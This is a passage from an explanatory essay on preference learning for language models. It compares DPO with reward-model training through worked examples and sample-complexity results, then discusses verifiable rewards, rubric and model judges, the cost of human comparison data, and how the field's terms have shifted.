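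This result means that the need to generate cannot be a general explanation, but it does not rule out Swamy and colleagues' narrower claim about how much data each method needs. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) examines both the amount of data and the limits of the models. The paper found that with unlimited comparisons, the better method depends on what the reward model and the policy can express.

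| What the models can express | Better method with unlimited data |
|---|---|
| The true reward and the best policy | Equally good |
| The true reward but not the best policy | Separate reward model, or a tie |
| The best policy but not the true reward | DPO, or a tie |
| Neither | Depends on the case |

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives a small example of a policy that is too limited. Three answers have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the starting policy gives each a probability of one third, so the average reward is 2. Training can adjust only one number, θ, and the answers' probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. Making the first answer more likely therefore makes the second, which has the highest reward, less likely.

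Suppose β is 1 and nearly all the comparisons are between the first answer and the third. People prefer the first, whose reward is higher by 1, and DPO matches this difference by setting θ close to 1. The probabilities of the three answers become about 67, 9 and 24 per cent, and the average reward falls to 1.85, even though every comparison was sound. A reward model with a separate score for each answer would learn all three rewards, given enough data. Reinforcement learning would then set θ to about −1, so the policy would give the best answer about two thirds of the time and the average reward would be 2.42.

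Language models have billions of adjustable numbers, but far fewer than there are possible answers, so in principle they can fail in the same way. The example doesn't show how often they do. Gopalan and colleagues also propose a corrected method, AuxDPO, which adds adjustable numbers to the loss. It consistently did better than DPO at matching human preferences that neither method had trained on.

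A separate reward model can work better than DPO when data is limited, even if both the reward model and the policy can represent everything they need to. People's judgements often depend on a few features of an answer. In a simplified task with two-token answers, Shi and colleagues show that if k of d features matter, a reward model's error can shrink in proportion to k log d / n, where n is the number of comparisons, while DPO's shrinks in proportion to d / n. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, k log d / n is about 14 times smaller, although achieving it requires an estimator that is hard to compute. DPO lacks this advantage because a policy has to account for how the answer will end when it chooses each token, so its probabilities depend on the starting model as well as on the few relevant features. In small experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, the reward model's advantage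 grew as the number of comparisons fell.

Shi and colleagues suggest that DPO beat PPO in Rafailov and colleagues' tests because the reward model was weak, but this can't be the whole explanation. In a test on writing positive film reviews, DPO also beat a version of PPO that received the true reward, so PPO must have fallen short of the best policy. Comparisons between the two methods depend on how well each is tuned, as well as on whether a separate reward model is a good idea.

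### Answers that a program can check

Some answers don't need a human judge. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models, Lambert contrasts a mathematics problem with two poems about an optimistic goldfish. People have to say which poem they prefer, but a program can check the solution. Engineers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model writes out its reasoning and then gives an answer, and the reward depends on the answer. If the shop's chatbot has to work out the postage for three parcels at £4.20 each with 10 per cent off, a program can give 1 for £11.34 and 0 for anything else. Reinforcement learning makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Developers trained well-known reasoning models, such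 as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, by having them try problems and applying reinforcement learning to their attempts.

Neither "preference learning" nor "reward learning" fits this method, because nobody compares answers and an engineer writes the reward instead of having it learned. The method returns to hand-written rewards, which people could not supply for driving or backflips. It works here because a correct sum is much easier to define than good driving. What the program checks still depends on what somebody wants. If it checks only the total, a rude answer or a lucky guess with the right total gets full marks.

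Exact matching is too strict when a correct answer can take many forms. An alternative is to reward the model according to the probability it assigns to a reference answer after reasoning. Using the logarithm of that probability helps on hard problems, because reasoning that raises the probability from 0.1 to 1 per cent then earns as much extra reward as reasoning that raises it from 10 to 100 per cent. With the probability itself as the reward, the first improvement would earn only a hundredth as much as the second. According to the 2026 paper, VeriFree, which uses the probability itself, produces no learning when the starting probability is almost zero.

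Engineers can also turn checkable answers into comparisons. In Lambert's example, an engineer asks a model to describe the ocean, once with an instruction to use lower-case letters and once without it, then marks the answer that obeys the instruction as preferred. DPO can train on such pairs. They are preferences only in Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier's broad sense, since no person has expressed a wish about either description.

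### Rubrics and model judges

Many requests have replies that are harder to check than a sum but easier to judge than a poem. There may be no single right reply to a complaint about a late parcel, but the shopkeeper can list what a good one contains: an apology, a new delivery date, and a refund if the delay is longer than three days. A language model can score a reply on each item in such a list, called a rubric, and a weighted total of the scores can serve as the reward.

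With a rubric, people state their preferences once as a general rule instead of answering case by case. The weighted total is an additive utility function, like those of Keeney and Raiffa. Such functions value each part separately, so they may greatly overrate a reply that promises a refund but gives no date. Rubrics can also produce comparisons for DPO or a reward model to learn from. Rafailov and colleagues mention earlier work in which people wrote a rubric and a language model used it to choose between answers.

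The judge can also work without a list. Razin and colleagues describe "generative" reward models, which are language models asked whether an answer to a request is good. The reward is the probability that the model assigns to the token "Yes". The model can reason in writing before giving a verdict, much as models do when solving mathematics problems. In Razin and colleagues' tests, the main conclusions about ordinary reward models also held for generative ones.

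A judge of this kind may need no new human comparisons, but if its developers trained it on people's comparisons, those people's preferences still affect the reward indirectly. An engineer who wants to know whose preferences a chatbot follows then has to examine the judge's training as well as the chatbot's.

Developers still use comparisons made by people where quality is a matter of taste. Lambert reports that a typical contract for human data costs about $500,000, and that buyers throw away much of the first batches. OpenAI has shown ChatGPT users two answers side by side and asked which they prefer. Arena, a company that grew out of a public site where people vote between models' answers, also sells such tests to businesses. In 2026, within about eight months of starting to sell them, it was earning at a rate of about $100 million a year. Few developers publish both their human comparisons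 and how they collected them, so outsiders can't check whether a finished model follows the instructions its labelers received.

### What people call it now

Lambert's course has separate lectures on reinforcement learning, reasoning models, DPO, and preferences and preference data. In 2019 these would have been parts of one subject. Engineers can now use DPO to train a model on preferences without reinforcement learning, and they can use reinforcement learning to train on checkable answers, which requires no preferences. Critch's forecast that preference learning would outlast any one training method has held up so far, although engineers have also found a new use for reinforcement learning.

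Researchers who work on language models tend to use "preference" for the whole family of methods that learn from comparisons. The full title of *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) refers to a unified theory of "preference learning", and Shi and colleagues use the same term in their title to cover both DPO and training with a reward model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, calls both methods "preference optimization" and presents them as mathematically connected ways to use the same comparisons. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) introduces DPO as an alternative method of "alignment".

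The term "reinforcement learning from human feedback" has become ambiguous too. Some writers count DPO as an example because it solves the same problem with the same data. Shi and colleagues reserve the term for the version with a separate reward model. Lambert recalls in *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of his book on the subject, that early papers often used "from human preferences" instead.

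The term "reward learning" remains common where a learned function has to guide an agent through many steps, as in the 2026 papers on active learning and on people's reasons for their choices. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, belongs to the same tradition. Lambert finds it odd that the literature on language models hardly mentions this method, given how similar it is to training a reward model.

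He also objects to treating "cost", "reward" and "preference" as interchangeable. He says costs are physical quantities that control engineers can measure and rewards are a convenient signal for reinforcement learning to maximize, but preferences may change while a labeler is still working through a batch. He accepts that turning preferences into rewards made the problem tractable, but blames that step for many of the biases in trained models. Reinforcement learning's guarantees assume a fixed reward, which a model fitted to shifting human judgements doesn't provide.
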